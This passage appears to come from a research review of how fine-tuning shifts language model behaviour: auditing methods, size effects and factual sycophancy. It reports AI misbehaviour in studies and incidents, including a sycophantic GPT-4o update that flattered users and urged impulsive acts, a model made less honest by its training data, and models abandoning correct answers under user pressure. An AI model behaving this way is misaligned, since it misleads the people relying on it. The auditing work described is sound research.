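A hypothesis with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss. One with high accuracy and low frequency describes a real but rare difference. For example, in tests of a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gave harmful advice was 100% accurate but applied to only 3.4% of pairs. The method also revealed that the model's average answer had shrunk from 495.8 tokens to 68.1, a change that the subject of the training data gave no reason to expect.

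The method also worked on a commercial model. Between the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a later preview, the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. Google had documented neither change. Searching by token-level divergence instead turned up mainly formatting differences.

The method failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. It reported shorter answers and more invented facts but missed the assumption, because the model never stated it in response to these prompts. A better judge would not have helped. The method is also better suited to comparing successive versions of an assistant than to comparing a base model with its tuned version, where the most obvious difference will be that only one of them answers the question.

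Someone with access to a model's weights can also search its internal states for changes. A crosscoder is a network that learns a shared dictionary of internal features for two models, which makes it easier to spot features that only one of them has. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends crosscoders for finding "unknown unknowns", but only as a first step before rigorous checks by other methods.

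### A sequential test for behavioural shift

Once someone has named a behaviour, the task is to check efficiently whether it has changed in a new version of the model. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every batch of prompts is a poor method because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, avoid this problem by treating evidence like a gambler's money. Their test needs a behaviour score between 0 and 1, such as the output of a toxicity classifier. The evidence, W, starts at 1.

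1. Draw a prompt and let the old and new models answer it.
2. Score both answers, giving b for the old model and b′ for the new one.
3. Multiply W by S = [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε).
4. If W has reached 1/α, stop and report a change. For a false-alarm rate α of 5%, the threshold is 20.
5. Otherwise, retrain φ on all the scores so far and draw another prompt.

Here φ is a small neural network that learns to distinguish the old model's scores from the new model's. The absolute value of its output stays within a fixed limit below ½, so W can never become negative. The tolerance, ε, is the largest difference the auditor will accept. The test measures this difference as the largest average gap between φ(b) and φ(b′) that any permitted network could produce.

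If the true difference is no larger than ε, the expected value of S is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which never exceeds 1, so the evidence does not tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, no matter how often the auditor checks it.

Suppose the behaviour score is 1 for a toxic answer and 0 for a clean one, and φ has settled at its limits of −0.2 for toxic answers and 0.2 for clean ones. The shares below are invented.

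| Result for a prompt | Share of prompts | S with ε = 0 | S with ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new model is toxic | 10% | 1.40 | 1.37 |
| Only the old model is toxic | 2% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Both get the same score | 88% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

With no tolerance, the logarithm of W grows on average by 0.10 · ln 1.4 + 0.02 · ln 0.6 = 0.0234 per prompt. It reaches ln 20, about 3.0, after roughly 130 prompts. A tolerance of 0.02 reduces the growth to 0.0034 per prompt, so the test needs about 870 prompts.

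The test can also miss changes slightly larger than the tolerance. In this example, the true difference is 0.4 · (0.10 − 0.02) = 0.032. With a tolerance of 0.025, the evidence would still shrink on average, because 0.0234 − 0.025 is negative. The limit on false alarms holds at every tolerance, but the proof that the test eventually detects a change assumes that the evidence grows fast enough.

Richter and colleagues tried the test on five versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, each tuned further on a group of tasks chosen to be unrelated to toxicity. Average toxicity rose. They set the tolerance at 0.0038, the difference produced by changing only the sampling settings, and the test consistently flagged all five versions. The most toxic version had been tuned to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences. It was more toxic than a model tuned to refuse less, though examples of stereotypes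 may not be as unrelated to toxicity as intended.

The tolerance is harder to choose than it looks from the formula. In a translation experiment, the researchers compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a multilingual model whose average score was 55% higher. The test detected no change after 600 prompts. They had set the tolerance to the difference that worked examples made to Llama's translations, which was nearly as large as the difference between the two models.

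The test still depends on a chosen behaviour score because its only inputs are b and b′, not the answers themselves. If a toxicity classifier gives a story the same score with or without a goblin, the test cannot detect the goblin, however many prompts are used. An auditor can combine several scores in one test, but setting a separate tolerance for each requires separate tests and a correction for multiple testing. The test will also usually miss changes that appear only after a rare trigger phrase.

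### Predicting side effects from the data

All of these methods are applied after training is over. An earlier warning would have helped with Claude Opus 4.7. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* reports that Anthropic trained the model partly on business-skill data, which turned out after release to have made it less honest.

The simplest way to get such a warning is to read the data, but people are not good at predicting side effects from it. On 64 datasets with known side effects, machine-learning researchers predicted an effect correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model was correct in 86%. The 50% guessing rate implies that participants chose from possible effects, so the task was probably easier than an open-ended search. The datasets were also far from typical, because the study had searched for ones with surprising effects.

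Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, estimate hidden effects from a model's internal states. They feed each training example to the model before tuning, record its internal state at the last token, and average these states over the dataset. Then they ask the same untrained model a test question, such as what its favourite animal is, while adding a multiple of the average to its internal state at every layer:

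new state = old state + α · average state of the training data

Here α sets the strength of the addition. The share of answers that name the target is the prediction. The researchers tried this on datasets meant to instil a preference for one animal, place or politician, from which people and language models had removed every visible hint. These are the percentages of answers from Qwen3-14B that named the target:

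| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The method predicted the right direction for three of the four targets, but got the size badly wrong for Reagan. For pandas, it predicted 23.2% on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and training produced 63.4%. The New York prediction probably failed for a different reason. Training on ordinary data also reduced the New York answer, to 0.8%, so the method may have detected the data's slight pull towards New York but missed the much larger effect of training itself.

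Even these predictions make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers tried several values of α and reported the best result. With four examples from the Reagan data, the prediction was 15.6% at α = 1, 17.6% at α = 2 and zero at α = 3, where the text became incoherent. An auditor who doesn't yet know the answer has no obvious way to choose α. Still, a rough warning was better than the alternatives in the study, since a keyword search and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, flagged none of the datasets. The method needs access to the model's internal states and a test question, so someone must already suspect a specific change, such as one involving pandas.

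### Asking the model

A tuned model might be able to describe its own changes. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, across many models that each have a known, deliberately implanted behaviour. With the adapter attached, each model learns to state its behaviour in words. The side effects of instruction tuning are not deliberately implanted, so the method may not work as well on them.

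Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, therefore used 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B that other people had published. They measured how readily each model complied with harmful requests in 13 categories and compared the results with those of its source model. They then trained an adapter to report whether the fine-tuned model had become safer, riskier or neither, using nine of the categories and about 80% of the models. The table shows the adapter's percentage accuracy on the rest. The probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's internal states as input.

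| Test | Source model | Adapter | Probe | Always the commonest label | Model asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, known categories | Qwen | 72.6 | 66.4 | 64.6 | 12.9 |
| New models, known categories | Gemma | 60.6 | 50.9 | 53.7 | 29.4 |
| Known models, new categories | Qwen | 66.9 | 64.8 | 43.7 | 26.7 |
| Known models, new categories | Gemma | 61.2 | 64.7 | 45.0 | 23.2 |
| New models, new categories | Qwen | 56.3 | 45.0 | 48.4 | 22.3 |
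| New models, new categories | Gemma | 51.9 | 47.1 | 51.0 | 31.8 |

Without the adapter, asking a tuned model how it has changed always gave results below the 33% expected from random guessing. The adapter helps, but in the test with new models and new categories, which is closest to finding an unexpected change, it beat always guessing the most common label by eight percentage points for Qwen and by less than one for Gemma.

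The results also don't show that the models have any special insight into themselves, since the probe did nearly as well in some tests and better in one. The adapter's advantage over the probe is that it can also write a report of 200 to 300 words on what changed. A judge model rated these reports well above those of models without an adapter, though the reports were weaker on new categories. But each question named a category of harm, so the results don't yet show that the method can raise a subject the question doesn't mention.

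### An order of use

For most audits, it makes sense to begin with the methods that assume least and turn whatever they find into a cheap, repeatable test.

| Step | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| 1. Have a strong language model read a sample of the training data | A few model calls |
| 2. Compare old and new answers to ordinary prompts, and screen them for overused words | 2,000 answers and at least 1,000 model calls |
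| 3. Run a broad suite on both models | About 19,300 test items per model |
| 4. Write a score for each worrying change and run the sequential test on every later version | Typically hundreds of prompts per behaviour |

Thede and colleagues used about 47,000 GPU hours, but that was to train and test every model in their study. Predicting effects from internal states is useful mainly before a large training run. For Qwen3-14B and pandas, the prediction took 449 seconds of GPU time and the training only 2,519, so at that scale a developer might as well train the model and test it. Self-description suits an organisation with dozens of variants of one source model, because the adapter has to be trained on many variants whose changes have already been measured.

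If a behaviour appears in none of n independent prompts, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 1,000 prompts the limit is 0.3%, which still allows up to 3,000 cases a day in a service with a million conversations a day. The limit applies only to behaviour that the method would have recognised, and only to prompts like those in the test. Most of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins came from the optional Nerdy personality, so an audit that used only the default settings would have missed most of them.

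## Do smaller models change more?

Developers often test a tuning recipe on a small model because it is cheaper, then apply it to a large one. These tests exaggerate the side effects if small models change more, and miss some if large models pick up habits that small ones don't. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns in a footnote that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about larger ones. The published results on size disagree, partly because researchers measured different things and partly because some of the trends come from the scoring.

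### A fair comparison

A fair test needs matched pairs of several sizes from the same family, because models from different families differ in much more than size. For instance, BLOOM-560M and Qwen3-0.6B have almost the same number of parameters, but BLOOM's training covered 350 billion tokens and Qwen3's about 36 trillion, according to *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026). Ideally, every size would also get the same tuning data and settings, but released models seldom do. The InstructGPT models, for example, had separate learning rates.

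The score of a model with N parameters can then be written as

score = c + a · log₂N + b · T + d · T · log₂N

where T is 0 for a base model and 1 for a tuned one, and c and b may differ between families. Subtracting the base score from the tuned score leaves b + d · log₂N, so d is the extra change for every doubling of size. This is the interaction between size and tuning, and the claim that smaller models change more is a claim about d. If tuning lowers scores, a positive d means that larger models lose less.

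Testing each size separately is a common but unreliable way to judge whether smaller models change more. Suppose tuning lowers a small model's score by 6 points, with a standard error of 2, and a large model's by 4 points, with a standard error of 2.5. Only the small model's loss is statistically significant, but the difference between the losses is just 2 points, with a standard error of 3.2, so it is no evidence of a size effect.

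The standard error should also reflect the number of models. With ten thousand questions, researchers can measure the change in one pair very precisely and still learn little about another family or a second tuning run. Holmström and colleagues studied 21 base models from five families, but note that their effective sample was closer to five because models in a family share their architecture, data and tokenizer. To check that a correlation didn't just reflect differences between families, they shuffled the scores within each family and counted how often the shuffled scores gave a correlation at least as strong. A single family with three sizes can prove little, because the sizes can come in six orders and a perfect trend will appear by chance one time in six. Most of the studies below have only two or three sizes per family, though a study of 56 models on false claims, described in the next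 section, does much better.

### Floors and ceilings

Researchers usually divide the change in score by the base model's score to allow for different starting points, but the limits of a test's scoring range can still make the change appear to depend on model size when it doesn't.

On questions with four options, a model that picks at random scores about 25%. Suppose a small model has learned 4% of the answers and a large one 60%, both pick at random on the rest, and tuning makes each lose half of what it had learned. The small model's score falls from 28% to 26.5% and the large one's from 70% to 47.5%, so the large model seems to have lost far more, although both lost the same share. Near the top of the scale, scores can instead make the better model seem to change less. If tuning cuts the odds of a correct answer to a third in both models, one that started at 95% falls to about 86%, while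 one that started at 50% falls to 25%.

| Invented case | Model | Before | After | Fall in points | Fall relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor: both forget half | Small | 28.0 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 5% |
| Floor: both forget half | Large | 70.0 | 47.5 | 22.5 | 32% |
| Ceiling: odds fall to a third | Small | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50% |
| Ceiling: odds fall to a third | Large | 95.0 | 86.4 | 8.6 | 9% |

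Subtracting the chance score before calculating the relative loss corrects for guessing. In the floor example, this gives a loss of 50% for both models. Near a ceiling, odds are better for comparison than percentages. A trend that disappears under a reasonable change of scale is weak evidence. A reversal, where tuning lowers the small model's score and raises the large model's, is much stronger evidence because it appears in points, percentages and odds alike.

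*An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) provides a real example of a floor. It reports that larger models forget more, though it may be cited as evidence that they forget less. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) summarises the finding correctly. Luo and colleagues took four sizes of BLOOMZ, which is already instruction-tuned, and trained each on five further tasks in turn, such as simplifying text and writing headlines. They measured forgetting as the relative fall in score, averaged over the five stages. The last column for each test below gives the final score corrected for guessing.

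| Size | Knowledge score | Reported forgetting | Above-chance score lost | Reading score | Reported forgetting | Above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 27.2 → 23.8 | 9.5% | all | 36.8 → 27.3 | 18.0% | 81% |
| 1.7B | 28.7 → 24.5 | 10.7% | all | 42.7 → 30.1 | 24.3% | 71% |
| 3B | 30.0 → 24.3 | 14.6% | all | 48.3 → 31.4 | 27.6% | 73% |
| 7.1B | 33.1 → 25.6 | 18.4% | 92% | 48.8 → 33.1 | 26.8% | 66% |

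Every model ended at about 25% on the knowledge questions, the score expected from guessing, so the largest model fell furthest because it started highest. On reading, the corrected losses tend to be larger for the smaller models. Luo and colleagues suggest that the larger models' stronger start may explain their result, and the corrected figures support this explanation. The study therefore doesn't show that larger models forget more. It also can't establish that smaller models forget more, because it covers only four sizes of one model family.

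### The first experiments

The idea that tuning harms small models goes back at least to FLAN, one of the first instruction-tuned models. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned five sizes of a Google base model on about 40 tasks phrased as instructions. They then tested the models on three kinds of task left out of training: judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering factual questions from memory, and common-sense reasoning. Tuning lowered the average score on these tasks for the models with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, but raised it substantially for those with 68 billion and 137 billion.

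Because the effect reverses with model size, a floor or ceiling could not have produced it. All five models also belonged to one family and were trained on the same tasks, apparently at the same learning rate, which may have suited some sizes better than others. The loss at small sizes was clearly a side effect, but the gain at large sizes was at least partly intended, since the researchers wanted the model to follow instructions for new tasks. The turning point, somewhere between 8 and 68 billion parameters, was found with models and training data from 2021, so it would be a mistake to expect it at the same size today.

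*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found a similar reversal after RLHF. Its main comparison averages seven tests, including HellaSwag, TriviaQA and two sets of school science questions. Without worked examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the average for small models and raised it for those with 13 and 52 billion parameters. With worked examples, the two large models scored about the same as before RLHF. Their gain without examples may therefore have come mostly from recognising what a question required, which the examples would have shown them. TriviaQA was an exception, with no improvement even at the largest sizes. On TruthfulQA, the gain from RLHF increased with size, so the larger models changed more on that test.

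InstructGPT, whose largest model lost the most on few-shot reading questions, is a warning against treating these two studies as a law.

### How predictable the stories become

The best recent evidence that smaller models change more comes from a study of fiction. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave models the beginning of a published story and compared the author's next sentence with one the model wrote. The same model was used to score both sentences for average surprise per token. A ratio of 2 means the author's sentence scored twice as high as the model's.

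Tuning raised this ratio in most families, and an appendix examines how the increase depends on size. These are the appendix's medians for stories from *The New Yorker*:

| Family | Size | Base ratio | Tuned ratio | Added by tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | 7B | 2.18 | 3.02 | 0.84 |
| OLMo-2 | 13B | 2.19 | 2.50 | 0.31 |
| OLMo-2 | 32B | 2.15 | 2.32 | 0.17 |
| OLMo-3 | 7B | 2.20 | 3.33 | 1.13 |
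| OLMo-3 | 32B | 2.16 | 3.00 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-3 | 4B | 2.21 | 3.92 | 1.71 |
| Gemma-3 | 12B | 2.16 | 3.27 | 1.11 |
| Gemma-3 | 27B | 2.34 | 3.61 | 1.27 |

The largest model in each family changed less than the smallest, and the same was true for a second collection of stories. The base models' ratios are almost equal, so different starting points can't explain the trend, which makes the study more convincing than most.

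The trend is less certain than its statistics suggest. Sui compared the smallest and largest size in each family on the same stories and found every difference significant at p < 0.001. That test shows that the result would probably hold for new stories, but it doesn't test whether it would hold for new models. Shuffling the sizes within families does test the trend across models. Of the 6 × 2 × 6 = 72 possible arrangements, six, including the real one, put at least as many pairs of sizes in the expected order as the real one does. The p-value is therefore 0.083, which is suggestive at best. Sui also points out that Gemma-3 breaks the pattern between 12 and 27 billion parameters, and the two OLMo-3 assistants come from different releases (3 and 3.1).

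Fitting the equation from the start of this section to the eight pairs gives a d of about −0.19, so each doubling of size reduces the increase by roughly 0.19. Model family matters more than size. At the same size, tuning raises the ratio by about 0.85 more in Gemma-3 than in OLMo-2, which is about as much as four doublings remove. In two families with only one size in the study, Llama 3.1 at 8 billion parameters and Mistral Small at 24 billion, tuning barely changed the ratio.

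The trend also depends on the measure. Sui prefers to measure how much the story so far raises the probability of the next sentence, because a model will inevitably assign high probability to its own writing. By this measure, the OLMo base models already depended more on the preceding text than human authors do. Tuning widened that gap, but by less in larger models. In Gemma-3, tuning slightly narrowed the gap with human authors at 4 billion parameters and widened it at 27 billion. When the measure is limited to points where the model's prediction of the next word is uncertain, tuning's effect on OLMo-3 grows with size, from 0.04 to 0.47. The safest conclusion is that tuning makes the wording of small models' stories more predictable than that of large models' stories, at least in these three families.

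### Stereotypes and changes inside the network

Tuning can also push small and large models in opposite directions. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2024) used BBQ, a test that asks about people from different social groups. In its ambiguous questions, the passage doesn't contain the answer, so the right response is "unknown". The score runs from −100, when every answer goes against the stereotype, to 100, when every answer follows it.

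| Pair | Base | Tuned | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.95 | 15.71 | +3.76 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −3.89 | 5.83 | +9.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.59 | 1.38 | −17.21 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.36 | 0.15 | −4.21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −1.25 | 0.07 | +1.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.42 | −0.15 | −0.57 |

The 3- and 4-billion-parameter models gave more stereotyped answers after tuning, while the others in the table ended close to neutral. But the largest shift by far was an improvement in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, so these results fit the claim that smaller models get worse, but not the claim that they change more. The two largest models also started so close to zero that there was almost nothing to correct. Each score is an average over several social categories, so opposite biases can cancel out.

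After tuning, Llama 3.2 3B became both more cautious and more biased. It replaced many of its biased answers with "unknown", but it did this more often for answers that went against the stereotype, so the answers it still gave were more stereotyped than before. When Jeong and colleagues used another test that has no "unknown" option, stereotyped preferences returned, especially in the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models. Yet on that test, tuning changed the answers of larger models, such as Gemma 2 27B, more than those of smaller ones.

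One of the largest changes in a small model was internal. Holmström and colleagues measured how far models use the same internal representations for different languages, partly through λ, the share of tokens whose internal state looks more typical of another language than of the token's own. Instruction tuning raised λ from 0.21 in BLOOM-560M to 0.84 in BLOOMZ-560m, while the 7.1-billion-parameter version and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model changed only modestly.

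This is weak evidence that smaller models change more, because the larger base models started at 0.79 and 0.90. λ can't exceed 1, so neither could have risen by 0.63. Holmström and colleagues also argue that λ is unreliable, because it often reflects only two dominant directions in the network. On the measure they recommend instead, the small model rose from 0.25 to 0.37, still below the 7.1-billion-parameter base model's 0.40. BLOOMZ's tuning covered tasks in many languages, so the change may have been intended. It seems fairer to say that tuning helped the small model catch up with the larger ones.

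*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, but for continued pretraining rather than instruction tuning. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues trained eight Qwen assistants, from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on the same German medical texts, then merged each model's weights with those of the original assistant. The mix of tokens in the models' answers changed less at larger sizes, as measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. Because the models were already tuned and the new data contained no instructions, this supports the idea that small models generally change more in training, more than it supports a claim about instruction tuning.

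### Where larger models change as much or more

The clearest counterexample concerns moral judgement. Suppose someone releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing but not caring that it will affect other people. People tend to say that the person caused the effect intentionally if it is harmful, but unintentionally if it is helpful. This asymmetry is called the Knobe effect.

Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked base and tuned models to rate intention from 0 to 10 in 40 harmful and 40 helpful scenarios. They repeated this 283 times per model. The effect is the average rating for harm minus the average rating for help, which was 3.15 in an earlier experiment with people.

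| Pair | Base effect | Tuned effect | Tuned rating, harmful | Tuned rating, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.09 | 3.08 | 7.76 | 4.68 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 9.92 | 6.09 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.39 | 6.07 | 9.83 | 3.76 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.05 | 1.70 | 6.97 | 5.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 8.15 | 6.55 |

Tuning produced the effect at every size. It grew with size in Gemma and stayed about level in Llama, so neither family supports the idea that small models change much more. Raimondi and colleagues suggest that larger models can absorb abstract moral concepts better, but the Llama results don't support that explanation.

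The growth in Gemma depends heavily on the 27-billion-parameter model, whose result is also the least reliable. Its average rating for helpful effects had a standard deviation of 1.76 between runs. Averages of 40 independent ratings on this scale could have a standard deviation of at most 0.79, so something other than sampling noise must have varied between runs. The low effects in base models are also hard to interpret because, as in the earlier tests of cognitive biases, a base model can score near zero without really doing the task.

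Larger models can also lose more skill. In *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, after tuning, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder gained 0.6 points on the larger of the paper's infilling tests, while the 14-billion-parameter version lost 7.6. Munjal and colleagues tested school mathematics without worked examples and found that Qwen3-14B lost 31 points and Qwen3-0.6B lost less than 2. The larger model may only have struggled with the required format, but its behaviour still changed much more than the smaller model's.

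In the broadest comparison, Thede and colleagues ran a suite of tests on seven existing assistants and found no overall trend with model size. Size had no consistent effect on reasoning, code, multilingual skill or the refusal of unsafe requests. However, smaller models clearly lost more accuracy in citing sources, and mainly small and medium models got worse at mathematics and at covering a question fully.

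Those exceptions may partly reflect differences between model families. The study's small models have 4 billion parameters, and its large ones have 70 or 80 billion. The small group therefore excludes Llama 3.1 and 3.3, which have no 4-billion version, and the large group excludes Gemma 3, which has no version that large. Gemma was among the families that changed most, so its absence makes large models look more stable. The 80-billion Qwen model also uses only part of its network for each token, so it is unclear how large to consider it.

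### Sorting the results

The effect of tuning can depend heavily on whether the starting model was a base model or an existing assistant. When Luo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama base model on their five tasks, its knowledge score fell from 37.3% to 24.1%, roughly chance. Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of the same model, fell less, from 39.3% to 29.9%. The table therefore separates the two kinds of starting model.

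| Measure | Source | Sizes | Starting model | Result as size increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen tasks | Wei and colleagues | 422M–137B | Base | Loss turns into gain |
| Seven general tests, no examples | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Up to 52B | Base | Loss turns into gain |
| Few-shot reading questions | Ouyang and colleagues | 1.3B–175B | Base | Largest loss at the largest size |
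| Surprise in stories | Sui | 4B–32B | Base | Smaller change |
| Stereotyped answers | Jeong and colleagues | 3B–70B | Base | Worse at 3B and 4B, mostly near neutral above |
| Shared representations across languages | Holmström and colleagues | 560M–8B | Base | Smaller change, probably a ceiling |
| Code infilling | *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* | 1.5B–14B | Base | Larger loss in Qwen |
| School mathematics, no examples | Munjal and colleagues | 0.6B–14B | Base | Larger loss in Qwen |
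| Knobe effect | Raimondi and colleagues | 1B–27B | Base | Larger in Gemma, level in Llama |
| Knowledge and reading | Luo and colleagues | 1.1B–7.1B | Tuned | Reported as more forgetting, but a floor explains it |
| Broad suite | Thede and colleagues | 4B–80B | Tuned | No consistent trend |
| Tokens used, after further pretraining | Doll and colleagues | 0.5B–8B | Tuned | Smaller change |

These results don't support a general rule that smaller models change more. The strongest evidence for one comes from two early studies, which found that tuning from a base model reduced general ability in small models and improved it in large ones. Even for general ability, though, the reading, infilling and mathematics results show the opposite pattern. Measures of which words a model uses also tend to show larger changes in small models, but they cover few model families, and one of the two studies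 involved no instruction tuning. For judgement, the direction depends on the bias. Small models became more stereotyped while most large ones didn't, but large models acquired the Knobe effect at least as strongly as small ones.

Among models that were already assistants, size predicts little after correcting for the floor in the BLOOMZ scores, and model family often predicts more. A pilot run on a small model can underestimate or overestimate the effect in a larger one. Gemma-2-2B showed about half the Knobe effect of the 27-billion-parameter version, while tuning increased story predictability about five times as much in OLMo-2-7B as in the 32-billion-parameter version.

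## Giving in to false claims: where size reverses the effect of tuning

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what a user believes or wants to hear, even when it is wrong or unhelpful. The evidence on how model size changes the effect of tuning is broadest for this behaviour. When a user asserts something false, tuning usually makes a large model better at keeping to the correct answer, but it can make a small model much worse at this.

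### Opinions, approval and facts

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) distinguishes two forms of sycophancy. Opinion sycophancy is agreeing with the user on questions that have no correct answer, such as political ones. Some of it is harmless, because people may reasonably want advice that fits their own values. Factual sycophancy is abandoning a correct, verifiable answer under social pressure, which is an error whatever the user prefers.

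The best-known unintended case was more about pleasing users than about agreeing with false claims. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

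The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased sycophancy further because users can favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and did not describe retraining the model without the ratings, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

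OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test before launch measured sycophancy, and the company released the update. The users' approval was poor evidence of safety, since a reward for approval was a suspected cause of the sycophancy.

Approval and accuracy can also move in opposite directions during tuning. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at every released stage of training. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models dropped a correct answer when the user disputed it, agreed with the user's stated opinion, and flattered the user or spared their feelings when giving personal advice.

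| Behaviour | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 42.6 |
| Drops a correct answer | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 67.9 |
| Drops a correct answer | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with an opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Agrees with an opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 93.5 |
| Agrees with an opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 93.5 |
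| Flatters or spares the user | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.5 |
| Flatters or spares the user | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 86.8 |
| Flatters or spares the user | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 74.0 |

By the end of instruction tuning, all three models agreed with opinions and flattered users more than their base models did, but dropped fewer correct answers. A study that tested only one of these behaviours could conclude that tuning either increases or reduces sycophancy, depending on which one it tested. The first row also doesn't show that SmolLM3's rate of dropped answers fell to 24.5% in an extra stage between the base model and instruction tuning, and that instruction tuning then more than doubled it.

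Preference tuning, which many researchers blame for sycophancy, raised the sycophancy score in only four of Yang and colleagues' nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The effect depends on what the reward favours, so these results don't rule out preference tuning as a cause in general. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the starting model's high-reward answers. A reward built partly on thumbs-up ratings could easily meet that condition.

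### A flip as a threshold event

Researchers usually report factual sycophancy as a flip rate, the share of correct answers that a model abandons. De Marez and colleagues point out that this number mixes two properties, how strongly the model prefers the truth to begin with and how far pressure moves it. To separate them, they define the truth margin as

S₀ = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer)

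where both probabilities come from a neutral prompt. If Sₜ is the same quantity under pressure of type t, the shift is

ΔSₜ = Sₜ − S₀

A negative shift is a move towards the false answer. A flip occurs when the model initially prefers the truth (S₀ > 0) but prefers the falsehood under pressure (Sₜ < 0). Since Sₜ = S₀ + ΔSₜ, a flip occurs only if the shift towards the falsehood, −ΔSₜ, is larger than the initial margin S₀.

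The same identity splits any difference between two models, A and B, on the same question. Writing Sₜ as S₀ + ΔSₜ for each model and subtracting gives

Sₜ(B) − Sₜ(A) = [S₀(B) − S₀(A)] + [ΔSₜ(B) − ΔSₜ(A)]

The first bracket, the margin part, is positive if B favours the truth more strongly before any pressure. The second, the sensitivity part, is positive if the pressure moves B less towards the falsehood.

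In the following invented example, tuning widens the margin and also makes the model easier to push, at both sizes.

| Model | Margin S₀ | Shift ΔSₜ | Margin under pressure Sₜ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, base | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.2 | holds |
| Small, tuned | 2.0 | −2.6 | −0.6 | flips |
| Large, base | 2.5 | −3.0 | −0.5 | flips |
| Large, tuned | 8.0 | −5.0 | 3.0 | holds |

For the small model, the margin part is +1.0 and the sensitivity part is −1.8, a net loss of 0.8, so the model changes its answer after tuning. For the large model, the parts are +5.5 and −2.0, a net gain of 3.5, so it now keeps its answer. Tuning changes each property in the same direction at both sizes but has opposite effects on behaviour.

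### Testing 56 models

De Marez and colleagues applied this method to 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, from six families: OLMo 2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2. Each question offered the true answer and one plausible false one. The researchers swapped the order of the options and averaged the results to cancel any preference for a position.

A model can only give in to a false claim if it could otherwise answer correctly, so two filters removed questions that a model might have got right by luck. The model had to prefer the true answer under a neutral prompt, and it had to give the right answer at least once in 20 attempts without any options to choose from. Models answered most of the remaining questions reliably, with a median of 19 correct attempts out of 20.

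Each remaining question then appeared with 13 kinds of social pressure, eight of which endorsed the false answer. The percentages are flip rates averaged across all the models.

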